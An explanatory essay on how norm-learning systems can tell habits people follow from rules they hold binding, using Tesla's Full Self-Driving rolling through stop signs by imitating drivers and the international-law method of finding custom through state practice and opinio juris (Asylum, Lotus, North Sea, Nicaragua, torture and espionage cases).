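# Separating what people do from what they hold binding when learning norms from behavior

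## What separates a habit from a rule people hold binding?

Norm learning means having a machine work out what a community requires, forbids and allows from records of what people do and say. Much of this work starts from conduct, because conduct is easy to record. But people break their own rules, and some rules they break most of the time, so a machine that copies what people do may copy their violations too. International lawyers face a similar problem. Much of the law between states is unwritten, and to find it lawyers ask both what states generally do and whether states accept that conduct as law, an attitude they call *opinio juris*. They can then treat a state that acts differently as having broken the rule, instead of concluding that there is no rule. A stop sign illustrates the difference between a habit and a rule, which we need to understand before asking whether a machine could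 do the same.

### The stop sign

In August 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a ride around Palo Alto in a Model S running version 12 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driving software. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that at one intersection the car slowed at a stop sign and rolled over the painted line without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who headed the software team and was in the car, said data analyzed by Tesla showed that only 0.5 percent of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted, though the drive suggests that the training had not fully worked.

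Version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Musk said version 12 had basically none of that code and no line about stop signs. It learned from video of people driving, and people tend to roll through stop signs. The 0.5 percent figure for full stops deserves some caution because it comes from a live stream remark that didn't define a full stop, and a slightly looser definition could change it a lot. Still, few people who have watched a quiet suburban intersection will doubt that full stops are uncommon.

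In an earlier case, Tesla built the rolling stop on purpose. In January 2022 it recalled 53,822 cars whose software rolled through stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a feature, released in October 2020, that took a car through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. Nothing in the report suggests that the software learned this from people. The car stopped fully unless the driver had switched the feature on, the car was already below that speed, visibility was good, every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 miles per hour or less, and the software detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The feature belonged to a mode called "Assertive" and appeared to violate state laws that require a complete stop, as Claims Journal (2022) reported. Tesla disabled it after two meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety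 Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The company knew of no collisions.

The regulator's later inquiries do not show that either. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) counts 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, but assigns no cause. Most of the reports concern cars that entered intersections on a red light or moved into opposing lanes. Some of the cars had stopped completely at the red light and then driven on, and several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which looks more like trouble with a particular signal than something learned from drivers. That December, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to explain how the system works, including its "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control"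 feature.

A year later, NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) recorded a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed past schools, with three video links as evidence and no reported crashes. The petition is not yet an investigation. NHTSA has until about January 21, 2027 to grant or deny it, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

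A self-driving car may speed because it learned the habit from people, because it was designed to, or because it misread a sign, and someone watching from the roadside couldn't tell which. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, describes tests by a Belgian road-safety group in which FSD displayed the wrong speed limit in 90 percent of the 30 km/h zones. A car that has the limit wrong can speed without imitating anyone.

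Tesla appeals to what other drivers do in *Article 39*, its case for approval in Europe. The document describes a network that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans", and asks that the car be allowed to sometimes exceed the speed limit it has detected to fit in with surrounding traffic. As evidence, Tesla offers 708 samples of driving above the detected limit and reports that in 98 percent of the high-speed cases the car went no faster than the median of the traffic around it. The argument has some merit, because a car that drives very slowly in fast traffic may be dangerous. But the median speed only measures how fast people drive, which doesn't settle whether they are permitted to drive that fast. EU member states could vote on the approval on December 15, 2026, according to *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC).

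### Habits, rules and expectations

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished habits from social rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). If most people in a town go to the cinema on Saturday nights, that is enough to make it a habit of the town, and someone who stays home has done nothing wrong. With a social rule, people criticize those who depart from it and press them to conform. They regard the departure as a good reason for the criticism, and the person criticized often agrees. At least some members of the group must also regard the conduct as a standard for everyone, including themselves. Hart called this the internal aspect of rules. People can accept a rule without feeling any compulsion, and they show their acceptance by criticizing departures, demanding conformity, conceding that such criticism is fair, and using words like "ought" and "must".

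Hart uses a traffic light to show what an outside observer misses. Someone who watches the light for long enough can predict that cars will probably stop when it turns red, much as people predict rain from clouds. The prediction is correct, but it leaves out that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop.

At a stop sign, the same observer would predict that the next car will roll through. Hart's test is to look at what happens to the drivers who roll. A police officer who sees it may write a ticket. The driver will probably plead that the road was empty, and a driver who offers that excuse takes the duty to stop for granted. This looks like a rule that people break. Yet passengers seldom object to a slow roll at an empty intersection, and the driver behind may honk at someone who stops for too long. Drivers may actually hold one another to a looser rule, something like "slow right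 down and give way", and the 0.5 percent figure is consistent with either that rule or a full-stop rule that people break.

Hart's account partly explains how the law can require drivers to come to a full stop even if they don't consider the rule binding. He argues that a legal system needs its officials to accept its standards, while ordinary citizens need only obey most of the time. But anyone who wants a machine to learn the rule must specify whose acceptance counts, because drivers and officials may disagree.

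Social psychologists draw a similar distinction and are more interested in motives. Robert Cialdini, Raymond Reno and Carl Kallgren (1990) distinguished descriptive norms, which concern what most people do, from injunctive norms, which concern what people approve or disapprove of. Both affect behavior. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, cite the finding of Cialdini's team that people littered more in a place already full of litter. Seeing that others had littered was apparently enough to influence them, though litter on the ground hardly shows that anyone approves of littering. At the stop sign, the descriptive norm is to roll and the injunctive norm, at least officially, is to stop. Drivers feel the influence of both but mostly follow the descriptive norm, so a film of their driving is poor evidence for the injunctive one.

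How people respond to an action is better evidence of what they hold binding than the action alone. Olson and Forbus imagine a child who sees her sister share a toy and then hears their mother praise the sister. The sharing is evidence of what people do, and the praise is evidence of what they approve of. A recording that stopped before the mother spoke would leave out the evidence of approval.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), bases the distinction on what people believe about others when deciding what to do. An empirical expectation is a belief that others behave in a certain way. A normative expectation is a belief that others think one ought to behave that way, and may punish those who do not. On this account, people follow a social norm because they prefer to comply provided they have both expectations.

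A driver may expect everyone else to roll through a stop sign but believe that others think drivers should stop. This driver has the normative expectation but not the empirical one, so the preference for stopping lapses, and the driver rolls through despite knowing what the sign requires. Hart's test can detect a rule that people neglect. Bicchieri's account also explains the neglect, and it predicts that this driver would start to stop if other drivers visibly did, whereas a driver who cared nothing for the rule would keep rolling.

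Researchers who build norms into machines have to choose a definition of a norm. One definition, which Olson and Forbus attribute to Vasanth Sarathy, counts something as a norm only if enough people follow it and also demand that others follow it. If Elluswamy's figure is anywhere near right, coming to a full stop is not a norm under this definition, however many people demand it. Olson and Forbus reject the definition because they think it assumes too good a world. Their system stores how common an act is separately from whether it is obligatory, optional or impermissible. They give the example of cheating, which is common even though few people would call it permissible. Their approach is clearly better for studying widespread wrongdoing, because the first definition excludes widely broken rules from the start.

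In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, Dönmez and Falenska (2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language technology behave in socially desirable ways. The papers often didn't specify whether the standard for desirable behavior was a value, a moral judgment or a social norm.

### Learning from demonstrations

Tesla's version 12 learns from demonstrations. A demonstration is a recording of a situation and what a person did in it. The machine uses many demonstrations to build a policy, which is a function that takes a situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The most direct way to build a policy is imitation, which means training it until it matches what the people in the recordings did in each kind of situation.

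Suppose Tesla had 1,000 recordings of drivers at stop signs and Elluswamy's figure held exactly, so that 5 drivers stopped and 995 rolled. Call the policy's probability of rolling *p*. Training looks for the *p* that makes the recordings most probable, which means maximizing

995 log *p* + 5 log(1 − *p*).

The maximum is at *p* = 0.995, so the policy rolls exactly as often as people do. If the car always takes the most probable action, it never stops fully. More data of the same kind would not help, because a million recordings would still give 0.995 and would only make the engineers surer of it.

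Engineers could correct the policy by counting each full stop many times over. For the car to stop 99 percent of the time, each recorded stop would have to count as much as about 19,700 rolls. The recordings don't show what weight to use, or even that stopping is the action to favor. Engineers must get this from another source, which at Tesla was the regulators, if Musk's account is right.

In a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted by Greenspun (2023), the Tesla engineer Dhaval Shroff explains that the company trained only on recordings of people who had handled a situation well. Human graders scored the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". A grade is a judgment about conduct, so the training included some information about approval. But it may have been the wrong information for separating habits from binding rules, because a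 passenger is unlikely to take away a star for a gentle roll through a stop sign at an empty intersection. If the graders had been strict about stop signs, they would have thrown out 199 of every 200 clips. According to the news site Teslarati, the biography also mentions a federal study, then under way, of whether automated cars should be allowed to copy human habits such as creeping at stop signs.

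Imitation copies the drivers' rolling without modeling the reasons for it. Other methods assume that a driver has a goal and try to express it as a reward function, a numerical score for states or actions that the driver is assumed to maximize. A driver's reward function might subtract a little for each second of delay, more for a fine and a great deal for a crash. The main advantage of a reward function over a copied policy is that a machine can use it to plan for situations that nobody recorded. Unlike a table of frequencies, a reward function can also include a penalty for rolling that the driver feels but that the time saved usually outweighs. Whether anyone can recover such a penalty from the driving alone is a mathematical question about inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of reward functions from behavior.

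### Four combinations

Whether people practice something and whether they hold it binding are separate questions, so there are four possible pairs of answers.

| | Held binding | Not held binding |
|---|---|---|
| **Practiced** | Waiting one's turn in a line | Carrying an umbrella in the rain |
| **Not practiced** | Stopping fully at a stop sign on an empty road | Walking to work backwards |

When someone pushes into a line, others complain and think they are entitled to, whereas someone who leaves their umbrella at home just gets wet. Coming to a full stop at a stop sign is binding if we go by the law and the police, though, as already mentioned, drivers themselves may not think so. Walking backwards is rare, but anyone may do it.

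A machine that imitates people will wait in line and carry an umbrella. Not knowing that only waiting in line is a duty does little harm, at least until the machine has a reason to skip one of them. Imitation goes wrong when people rarely do what a rule requires. People hardly ever come to a full stop at stop signs, and they hardly ever walk backwards, so a count of how often they do each gives the machine no reason to treat the two differently. The tickets drivers get for failing to stop, and the excuses they make, do give it a reason.

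## How do international lawyers find a rule in what states do?

No parliament makes law for the world's states, so a government that accuses another of breaking an unwritten rule can show that the rule exists only by pointing to how states behave and what they say about it. Article 38(1)(b) of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, lists among the sources of law "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law". A committee of jurists wrote those words in 1920 for an earlier court, and the drafters of the present Statute kept them in 1945. Critics call the wording imprecise, and it even seems backwards, since lawyers treat practice as evidence of custom. But it does name the two things lawyers have to prove, a general practice and its acceptance as law.

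From 2012 to 2018, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up 16 conclusions on how to identify rules of customary international law, with the British lawyer Michael Wood as rapporteur. The Commission's guide to that work, *Identification of customary international law*, records that the project began as a study of the "formation and evidence" of custom and got its present title in 2013. The new title fits better because the conclusions explain how to find a rule at a given time and only occasionally address how rules arise. The United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) gives the Commission's reasons for each conclusion. The conclusions are not binding. In *Identification of customary international law* (2018), the UN General Assembly took note of them and brought them to the attention of states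 and anyone else who has to identify such rules.

To find a rule, lawyers who follow the method need both a general practice and *opinio juris*, the states' sense that they have a legal right or duty to act as they do. The rule then binds almost every state, including those that never took part in the practice, which is a good reason to be strict about the evidence.

### Whose conduct counts

Lawyers first have to decide whose conduct to look at. This was hard in the stop sign example, because drivers and officials may accept different rules. It is easier with states, because the same governments follow the rules and complain when others break them.

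Under the United Nations conclusions, anything a ministry, legislature, court, army or other organ of the state does in its official capacity counts as practice. The conduct of international organizations also counts in some fields, such as those where the European Union exercises powers its members have transferred to it. The conduct of companies, charities, rebel groups and private citizens does not count, although a government's reaction to it may. Other states must know of the conduct, so a secret program does not count until it is revealed. Statements such as diplomatic protests can also count as conduct, and sometimes a practice consists entirely of them.

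A state may contradict itself. In a dispute between Germany and Italy that the Court decided in 2012, Italy argued that a state's immunity from foreign courts does not cover what its armed forces do during a war. A judgment of the Greek supreme court supported this argument. But the Greek government had refused to enforce that judgment, a special high court in Greece had taken the opposite view, and the supreme court later changed its position. The Court considered all of this and concluded that Greek practice contradicted Italy's argument. Someone who looked only at the first judgment would have wrongly counted Greece as supporting Italy.

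### When a practice is general

The conduct of all these states must form a general practice, meaning one that is widespread, representative and consistent. The Commission gives no number for any of these, because how often states have a chance to act depends on the subject. All states exchange diplomats, for example, but few have had to draw a seabed boundary.

Some states matter more than others for a given rule. A claim about navigation needs evidence from coastal states and from the states whose flags the ships fly, and a claim about foreign investment needs evidence from the countries that send capital and those that receive it. Lawyers call these the specially affected states, a term that the Commission says does not refer to a state's power.

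A practice is consistent if it is nearly uniform. In a 1951 case between Britain and Norway, the Court refused to recognize a ten-mile limit on the width of bays that a state could close off, because some states used that limit and others used different ones. A few departures do no harm, and a rule can also survive departures that states treat as breaches. Lawyers must also compare what states do in similar situations, a requirement that later mattered in the North Sea dispute. The practice need not have lasted for any fixed period, though the Commission rejects the idea that custom can form instantly.

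### A sense of right or duty

A practice can meet all these requirements and still be only a habit. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting heads of state, but none of them thinks the law requires it. A president who didn't get one might feel insulted but would have no legal complaint.

Rights work the same way. Portugal sent troops and armed police across Indian territory to reach its enclaves there until India stopped it, and it argued before the Court that it had always received permission. The Court held in 1960 that the need to ask defeated Portugal's claim to a right of passage. If Portugal had to request permission, the authorities on the other side could refuse it, even if they had always granted it before.

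To tell a rule from a habit, lawyers look for evidence of what states believe the law is. According to the United Nations commentary, the clearest evidence is a public statement on behalf of a state that the law requires, forbids or permits a practice. A protest is also evidence if it calls another state's conduct unlawful and not merely unfriendly. A published opinion by a government's legal adviser helps, unless the government declined to follow it. Lawyers can also use decisions in which national courts explain that international law obliged them to decide as they did. They give less weight to statements that are casual, made in the heat of the moment, or made by junior officials.

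States also reveal their views when they vote on United Nations resolutions, especially if a resolution claims to declare existing law. But governments vote for political reasons too, so lawyers read the resolution's exact wording, the debates before the vote and governments' explanations of their votes. Votes against a resolution and abstentions may show that states do not accept the rule.

Evidence should come from both the states that claim a right and the states that owe the matching duty. For example, a state asserts a right when it claims immunity before a foreign court. If the court grants immunity because it thinks international law requires it to, that is evidence of the matching duty. But states sometimes grant more immunity than the law requires, and the extra immunity is not evidence of how far the duty extends.

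### Why there are two inquiries

The Commission insists that lawyers establish each element separately and not infer one merely from the other. If they could infer acceptance from practice alone, every widespread practice would count as law, including the use of red carpets. If they could infer practice from acceptance alone, governments could make law by declaring that they accept a rule, even if they did not follow it.

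The two inquiries may still use the same material. When a national court grants immunity to a foreign state, the grant is practice, and the court's written reasons may show that it felt bound. Lawyers can read the judgment once for each question. Many begin with the practice, but it is equally proper to begin with a text that claims to state the law and then check whether states act accordingly.

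The word "merely" matters because conduct can be evidence of belief when the way states carry it out suggests a sense of duty. A government that complies while complaining about the burden the law puts on it gives stronger evidence of a sense of duty than one that complies without comment.

### Convenience and cost

After a military rebellion broke out in Peru on October 3, 1948, the authorities accused Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, the head of an opposition party, of leading it. He hid for three months, then took refuge in the Colombian embassy in Lima. Colombia classified him as a political refugee and asked Peru for a safe-conduct, a guarantee that he could leave the country unharmed. Peru refused. In the Asylum case, Colombia claimed that under a custom among Latin American states, the state granting asylum decides whether the refugee's offense was political, and its decision binds the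 other state.

Colombia listed many cases in which governments had granted and respected asylum. The International Court of Justice (1950) required Colombia to show a constant and uniform usage that expressed a right of the state granting asylum and a duty of the state where the embassy stood. The judges found contradictions in both the practice and the official statements, and that political expediency had strongly influenced the practice. They rejected Colombia's claim by fourteen votes to two.

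That part of the judgment illustrates the second element poorly, because the record was so inconsistent that the claim might have failed on practice alone. Colombia's request for a safe-conduct is a better example. The Court accepted that ambassadors who granted asylum undoubtedly had a practice of asking for a safe-conduct at once, without waiting for the local government to demand that the refugee leave. But an ambassador does not want a fugitive living in the embassy for months, and the government is often glad to see an opponent go. This shared interest was enough to explain the practice, so the Court refused to infer a legal duty from it. The earlier cases therefore did not oblige a government to let a refugee go when the interests diverged, as they did in Peru.

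This also explains why costly conduct is better evidence. According to the United Nations commentary, practice that goes against a state's clear interests, or costs it a lot, is more likely to reflect acceptance as law. The Commission gives no formula, but Bayes' rule expresses the reasoning:

odds of feeling bound, after the act = odds before × P(act if bound) / P(act if not bound).

In an invented example, a government that wants a refugee gone might issue a safe-conduct 95 times in 100 if it felt bound to and 90 times in 100 if it did not. The ratio is about 1.06, so the act is almost no evidence that the government felt bound. A government that badly wants to put the refugee on trial might issue one 60 times in 100 if it felt bound and 5 times in 100 if it did not, a ratio of 12. On these numbers, it would take about 46 independent safe-conducts from governments that wanted the refugee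 gone to provide as much evidence as one from a government that wanted a trial. If convenience alone explained the act, the ratio would be exactly 1, and no number of cases would help.

Even a costly act doesn't prove that a state considers itself legally bound, though. States sometimes pay for damage to foreign diplomatic property *ex gratia*, as a favor, while expressly denying that they owe anything. Lawyers might otherwise take the payment as evidence of a legal obligation, but the denial rules out that inference.

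### Abstention and silence

Motives are even harder to find when states do nothing. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided on the high seas with a Turkish ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, and eight Turkish sailors and passengers died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that only the state whose flag a ship flies may try its crew for a collision, and pointed out that other states had rarely brought such cases.

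The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, ruled against France in 1927. The judges reasoned that even if states had often refrained from prosecuting, this could reveal a custom only if they had refrained because they were conscious of a duty to do so. A prosecutor may drop a case for other reasons, such as weak evidence, witnesses who are away at sea, or a foreign government that is already dealing with the matter.

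Prohibitions are therefore especially hard to identify from practice. A state obeys a prohibition by not acting, so a state that never considered the forbidden act looks exactly like one that held back out of duty. The Commission counts inaction as practice only when it is deliberate, and warns against assuming that it was. Cases about prohibitions then tend to depend on the second element.

Failing to protest is a different kind of inaction, because it concerns another state's conduct. Under the United Nations conclusions, silence may show that a state accepts a practice as lawful if the circumstances called for a reaction and the state was in a position to react. Circumstances usually call for a reaction when the practice harms the silent state's interests or rights. A state is in a position to react only if it had the time and ability to respond and either knew of the practice or surely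 knew because the practice was so public. Even then, it may have kept quiet for another reason.

The judges in the Lotus case drew an inference of this kind. Italian and Belgian courts had earlier tried collision cases involving French and German ships, and neither France nor Germany seems to have protested. Both governments had an obvious reason to object if they thought the trials were unlawful, so their silence weakened France's claim. The judges gave little weight to the fact that many states had brought no prosecutions, and more to this silence.

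Silence can be most useful as evidence where written records are scarce. A case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, decided in 2009, concerned whether people living on the Costa Rican bank of a river had a customary right to fish there for food. The area was remote and thinly populated, so nobody would have documented the fishing. The Court found it particularly significant that Nicaragua, which owned the river, had let the practice continue for a very long time without denying the right. By the same standard, a passenger's silence when a driver rolls through an empty intersection shows very little acceptance, because the passenger loses nothing when the driver does this.

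A state can exempt itself from an emerging rule by objecting before the rule has formed. It must object clearly, let other states know, and keep objecting. Lawyers call such a state a persistent objector, and the rule does not apply to it while the objection lasts.

### The North Sea

All these points arose in a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Germany lies between Denmark and the Netherlands on a coast that curves inward. The three countries had agreed on boundaries close to shore but still had to divide the rest of the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that continues a country's land under the water. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, which makes every point on a boundary equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. On an inward-curving coast, two such lines bend toward each other and soon meet, which would have left Germany with a rough triangle of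 seabed cut off from the middle of the sea.

Denmark and the Netherlands relied on Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, which calls for an equidistance line where neighbors cannot agree and no special circumstances justify another boundary. Both had ratified the Convention, but Germany had only signed it, so Denmark and the Netherlands had to show that the rule bound Germany in some other way. The International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969) deals with several of these attempts.

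They first argued that Germany had accepted the rule through its own behavior. It had signed the Convention without objecting to Article 6, had once announced that it would ratify, and had cited other parts of the text in its own claims. The Court replied that Germany could have ratified the Convention if it had wanted to be bound. When a community provides a formal way to accept a rule and a member who could use it does not, vague signs of approval are weak evidence of acceptance. Germany had also reserved its position as soon as other states began to draw boundaries that might affect it.

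The two governments next argued that the 1958 conference had turned an emerging custom into settled law. The Court read the records of the International Law Commission, which had drafted Article 6, and found that the Commission had hesitated for years. It had settled on equidistance after consulting a committee of experts. The experts had considered equidistance alongside three other methods, mainly for territorial waters, and warned that it would be unfair in some cases. The judges thought the experts had been guided more by convenience and mapmaking than by legal theory. The Convention also allowed states to opt out of Article 6, though not out of Articles 1 to 3. A state cannot opt out of a customary rule whenever it likes, so the drafters probably did not regard Article 6 as customary law.

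The remaining evidence was what states had done since 1958. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen cases in which states had drawn, or planned to draw, shelf boundaries by equidistance. More than half of those states were, or soon became, parties to the Convention. They were presumably applying the treaty, and would have drawn the same lines whether or not they believed a customary rule also existed, so the Court drew no inference from their conduct.

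The conduct of states outside the treaty can be more informative, because they have no treaty duty to carry out. But these states had another reason to choose equidistance. The method is convenient, works on almost any coast, and leads competent cartographers to draw practically the same line. The Court found "not a shred of evidence" that these states believed they were applying a mandatory rule. It added that even many more such cases would not have been enough, since states must act in a way that shows they believe the law obliges them. Scholars have attacked this demanding standard.

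The practice had other weaknesses. Almost all the cases involved states facing each other across water, where a median line divides the space evenly, whereas Germany and its neighbors sit side by side on the same coast. The fifteen cases were a small share of the boundaries that the world's states might have to draw. The Convention had been in force for less than five years. That short period would not have ruled out a new custom if the practice had been extensive and nearly uniform. The judges put most stress on the missing sense of obligation.

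The Court also rejected Germany's claim to a "just and equitable share" of the seabed. The judges voted 11 to 6 to send all three countries back to negotiate, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. They did find a rule that neighbors must settle seabed boundaries by agreement and on equitable principles. They traced it to a United States proclamation of 1945, to similar proclamations by other states, and to the Commission's discussions.

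As more states join a treaty, fewer remain whose conduct could show that its rules also bind outsiders. If every state joined, they might all obey the rule for decades and still provide very little evidence of a custom. The United Nations commentary acknowledges this difficulty. Lawyers can look instead at how parties treat states outside the treaty, or at what those parties say about the source of their duties.

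### Belief without practice

Sometimes many governments believe in a rule, or say they do, but states' conduct does not match it. The Commission calls such a belief "mere aspiration". A General Assembly resolution may declare a rule by a large majority without changing the law if states' practice is absent, inconsistent or different from what the resolution declares. Two governments in a dispute also cannot create a general custom by agreeing that it exists, because the Court has to check whether other states follow it.

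In a 1996 advisory opinion, the Court considered whether custom specifically prohibited the use of nuclear weapons. No state had used one in war since 1945, but states were deeply divided over whether this restraint expressed a legal duty. The Court saw the beginnings of a belief that using them was unlawful. But several states still relied on deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by being ready to retaliate, and the Court concluded that the tension between this practice and the emerging belief prevented a customary ban from forming.

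The requirement of practice keeps governments from making law by declaring rules they do not intend to follow. It also makes it harder to recognize rules that people sincerely accept but rarely obey. Suppose the duty to stop fully at a stop sign depended on custom. If lawyers counted only the 0.5 percent of drivers who are said to stop, the rule would fail the practice requirement, however strongly everyone believed in it. It could survive only if lawyers treated the other drivers' conduct as breaches, a possibility the Court recognized in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment.

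## How can a rule survive being widely broken?

In the early 1980s the United States armed and financed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and laid mines in and near Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua took the case to the International Court of Justice. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about multilateral treaties, so the judges could not apply the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. They had to decide whether customary international law contained a similar ban, even though states had kept fighting wars since 1945.

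### Paragraph 186

The International Court of Justice (1986, para. 186) held that the rule against using force could survive violations if states generally followed it and departures were generally treated as breaches, not as signs of a new rule. The court didn't specify who has to treat them that way, but it presumably meant other states. It added that if a state seems to break a recognized rule but defends itself by relying on an exception within the rule, its defense confirms the rule, even if the exception doesn't cover what the state did.

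The United States had offered a defense of this kind, claiming that it was helping El Salvador and other neighbors defend themselves against Nicaragua. Self-defense is an exception to the ban on force, but the Court held that it applies only if the state receiving help has suffered an armed attack, declared that it was attacked, and asked for the help, and if the response is necessary and proportionate. The Court rejected the defense and ruled against the United States. But the United States still supported the ban by claiming an exception, because a government that thought it was free to use force would not have needed one.

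The Court reasoned similarly about the rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It admitted that violations were "not infrequent", and it considered whether states had come to believe in a right to help opposition movements whose cause seemed worthy. American officials had sometimes explained their interventions by citing a country's ideology, weapons or foreign policy. The judges read these explanations as statements of policy, not legal claims. No state had claimed a new legal right to intervene, so the existing rule remained in force.

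### Why an excuse counts as evidence

A departure with no explanation is evidence against a rule. An excuse can outweigh it, and Bayes' rule helps to show when:

odds of a rule, after an excused departure = odds before × P(departure if rule) / P(departure if no rule) × P(excuse if rule) / P(excuse if no rule).

The two excuse probabilities apply only to states that depart. Suppose states depart in 30 of 100 cases if there is a rule and in 60 of 100 if there is none. A departure alone then halves the odds that the rule exists. Suppose also that 80 of 100 departing states claim an exception if there is a rule, and 10 of 100 do so if there is none. The claim multiplies the odds by 8, so an excused departure multiplies them by 4 overall. Compliance multiplies them by only 1.75, so in this example an excused departure is stronger evidence of the rule than compliance is. A departure without an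 excuse divides the odds by 9.

The result depends on excuses being rare where there is no rule. If 40 of 100 departing states would plead self-defense out of habit even without a rule, the plea only doubles the odds that a rule exists, which cancels the effect of the departure. An insincere plea can still be informative, because a government will probably choose an excuse it expects others to accept.

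The Court's reasoning also assumes independent evidence of the rule. Paragraph 186 concerns departures from a "recognized" rule, and the judges said they had to assess practice in light of what states had already accepted. They found that acceptance mostly in treaties, declarations and votes for General Assembly resolutions. Without such evidence the argument would be circular, since a lawyer could dismiss any amount of contrary conduct as a breach. Someone with a record only of what states did, and not of what they said about it, could not use paragraph 186.

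The paragraph also does not protect a rule that almost everyone breaks, because states must still generally act in line with the rule. If the duty to stop at stop signs were purely customary, treating rolling stops as breaches would not save it. The duty survives because legislatures enacted it.

### Torture

The ban on torture has no exceptions. A 1975 UN General Assembly declaration ruled out even war and public emergency as justifications. Governments accused of torture therefore tend to respond in ways other than claiming an exception.

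Joelito Filártiga, the 17-year-old son of a doctor who opposed Paraguay's dictator, died in Asunción on March 29, 1976. His family said that Américo Peña-Irala, the city's inspector general of police, had tortured him to death. When Joelito's sister Dolly learned that Peña was living in Brooklyn, she sued him under a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American federal courts over violations of international law. A district judge dismissed the case because earlier decisions suggested that international law did not cover how a state treats its own citizens. The appeals court reversed the dismissal.

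In *Filartiga v. Pena-Irala*, Kaufman (1980) wrote for the appeals court that international law's ban on torture by officials was binding even though states often broke it. The evidence included treaties, UN declarations adopted without dissent, and bans in the constitutions of more than 55 countries, including Paraguay. The US State Department also reported that, in its general experience, no foreign government had asserted a right to torture its own nationals. Governments accused of torture usually denied it. Less often, they said that the officials had acted without authority, or that the treatment was rough but fell short of torture.

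The responses to Joelito's death fit this pattern. A member of Peña's household confessed to the killing and called it a crime of passion. Peña's Paraguayan lawyer said that Joelito's family could seek damages in Paraguay. Neither man suggested that the police were entitled to torture anyone.

A government that admits to rough treatment but denies torture accepts the ban on torture and disputes what counts as torture. This defense can succeed. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's treatment of prisoners, which included hooding, loud noise and sleep deprivation, was inhuman and degrading but was not torture.

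The International Court of Justice reached the same conclusion as Kaufman in a case about Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad living in Senegal. Belgium complained that Senegal had neither tried him for torture nor extradited him. In paragraph 99 of its judgment, the court described the ban on torture as customary law and as a peremptory norm, a rule from which states cannot exempt themselves by treaty (International Court of Justice, 2012). Belgium and Senegal already agreed that torture was a crime under customary law, so neither had reason to challenge the finding.

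The judges said the ban rested on "widespread international practice" as well as *opinio juris*. They cited treaties and declarations, the laws of almost all states, and regular denunciations of torture in national and international bodies. They did not estimate how often states torture people. Laws and official statements count as practice, but relying on them alone makes practice a weak check on what governments declare.

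The evidence for a customary ban on torture looks stronger if we count cases instead of countries. A country whose police torture one detainee in 1,000 belongs on a list of countries that torture, but its police did not torture the other 999. Torture can therefore occur in most countries and still be rare. But nobody has a reliable count, and police may refrain for reasons other than duty, so the case for the ban depends heavily on how governments respond when torture comes to light.

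Senegal responded similarly to its own failure to prosecute Habré. It repeatedly said it intended to prosecute him, and that it had never offered its lack of money as a justification. The Court still found that Senegal had broken its treaty duties. According to the United Nations commentary on custom, breaches of a rule are especially unlikely to prevent a general practice from being established if the state that breached it denies the violation or expresses support for the rule.

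### Espionage

Governments also deny peacetime spying, even though international law has no general rule about it, so denial alone cannot show that a rule exists. Spying can still break other rules, such as those that protect a country's territory, its airspace or the embassies on its soil. Lawyers disagree about whether widespread spying has created an exception to those rules.

In *Out of the Legal Wilderness*, Navarrete and Buchan (2019) argue that widespread spying has not created a legal right to spy. Most spying is secret, and secret conduct does not count as state practice. States that get caught also avoid claiming a legal right to spy. China denied involvement after an intrusion into Google's servers in 2010. Australia's prime minister refused to comment on Indonesian allegations in 2013. After a Soviet submarine ran aground in a restricted Swedish military zone in 1981, the Soviet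 Union said it had gone off course in poor visibility. The United States admitted in 1960 to sending spy planes over the Soviet Union, but it justified the flights by the danger of a surprise attack, not by a legal right.

Governments even avoid the word "espionage". In 1973 Fiji proposed that a ship should lose its right to pass through another country's coastal waters if it committed "any act of espionage". The eventual treaty refers to collecting information instead. Countries that expel foreign spies accuse them of activities incompatible with their status as diplomats. At a 1984 meeting of the International Law Commission, one speaker said that everyone spied and denied it.

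Other lawyers treat the lack of legal protest as acceptance. Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *Why Silence Isn't (Always) Golden* quotes the scholar Michael Schmitt, who finds it implausible that cyber spying violates sovereignty when it is so common and so rarely condemned on legal grounds. The post's reply is that a state cannot protest spying it has not discovered, which is a good answer for spying that stays secret but a weak one for the many intrusions that become public.

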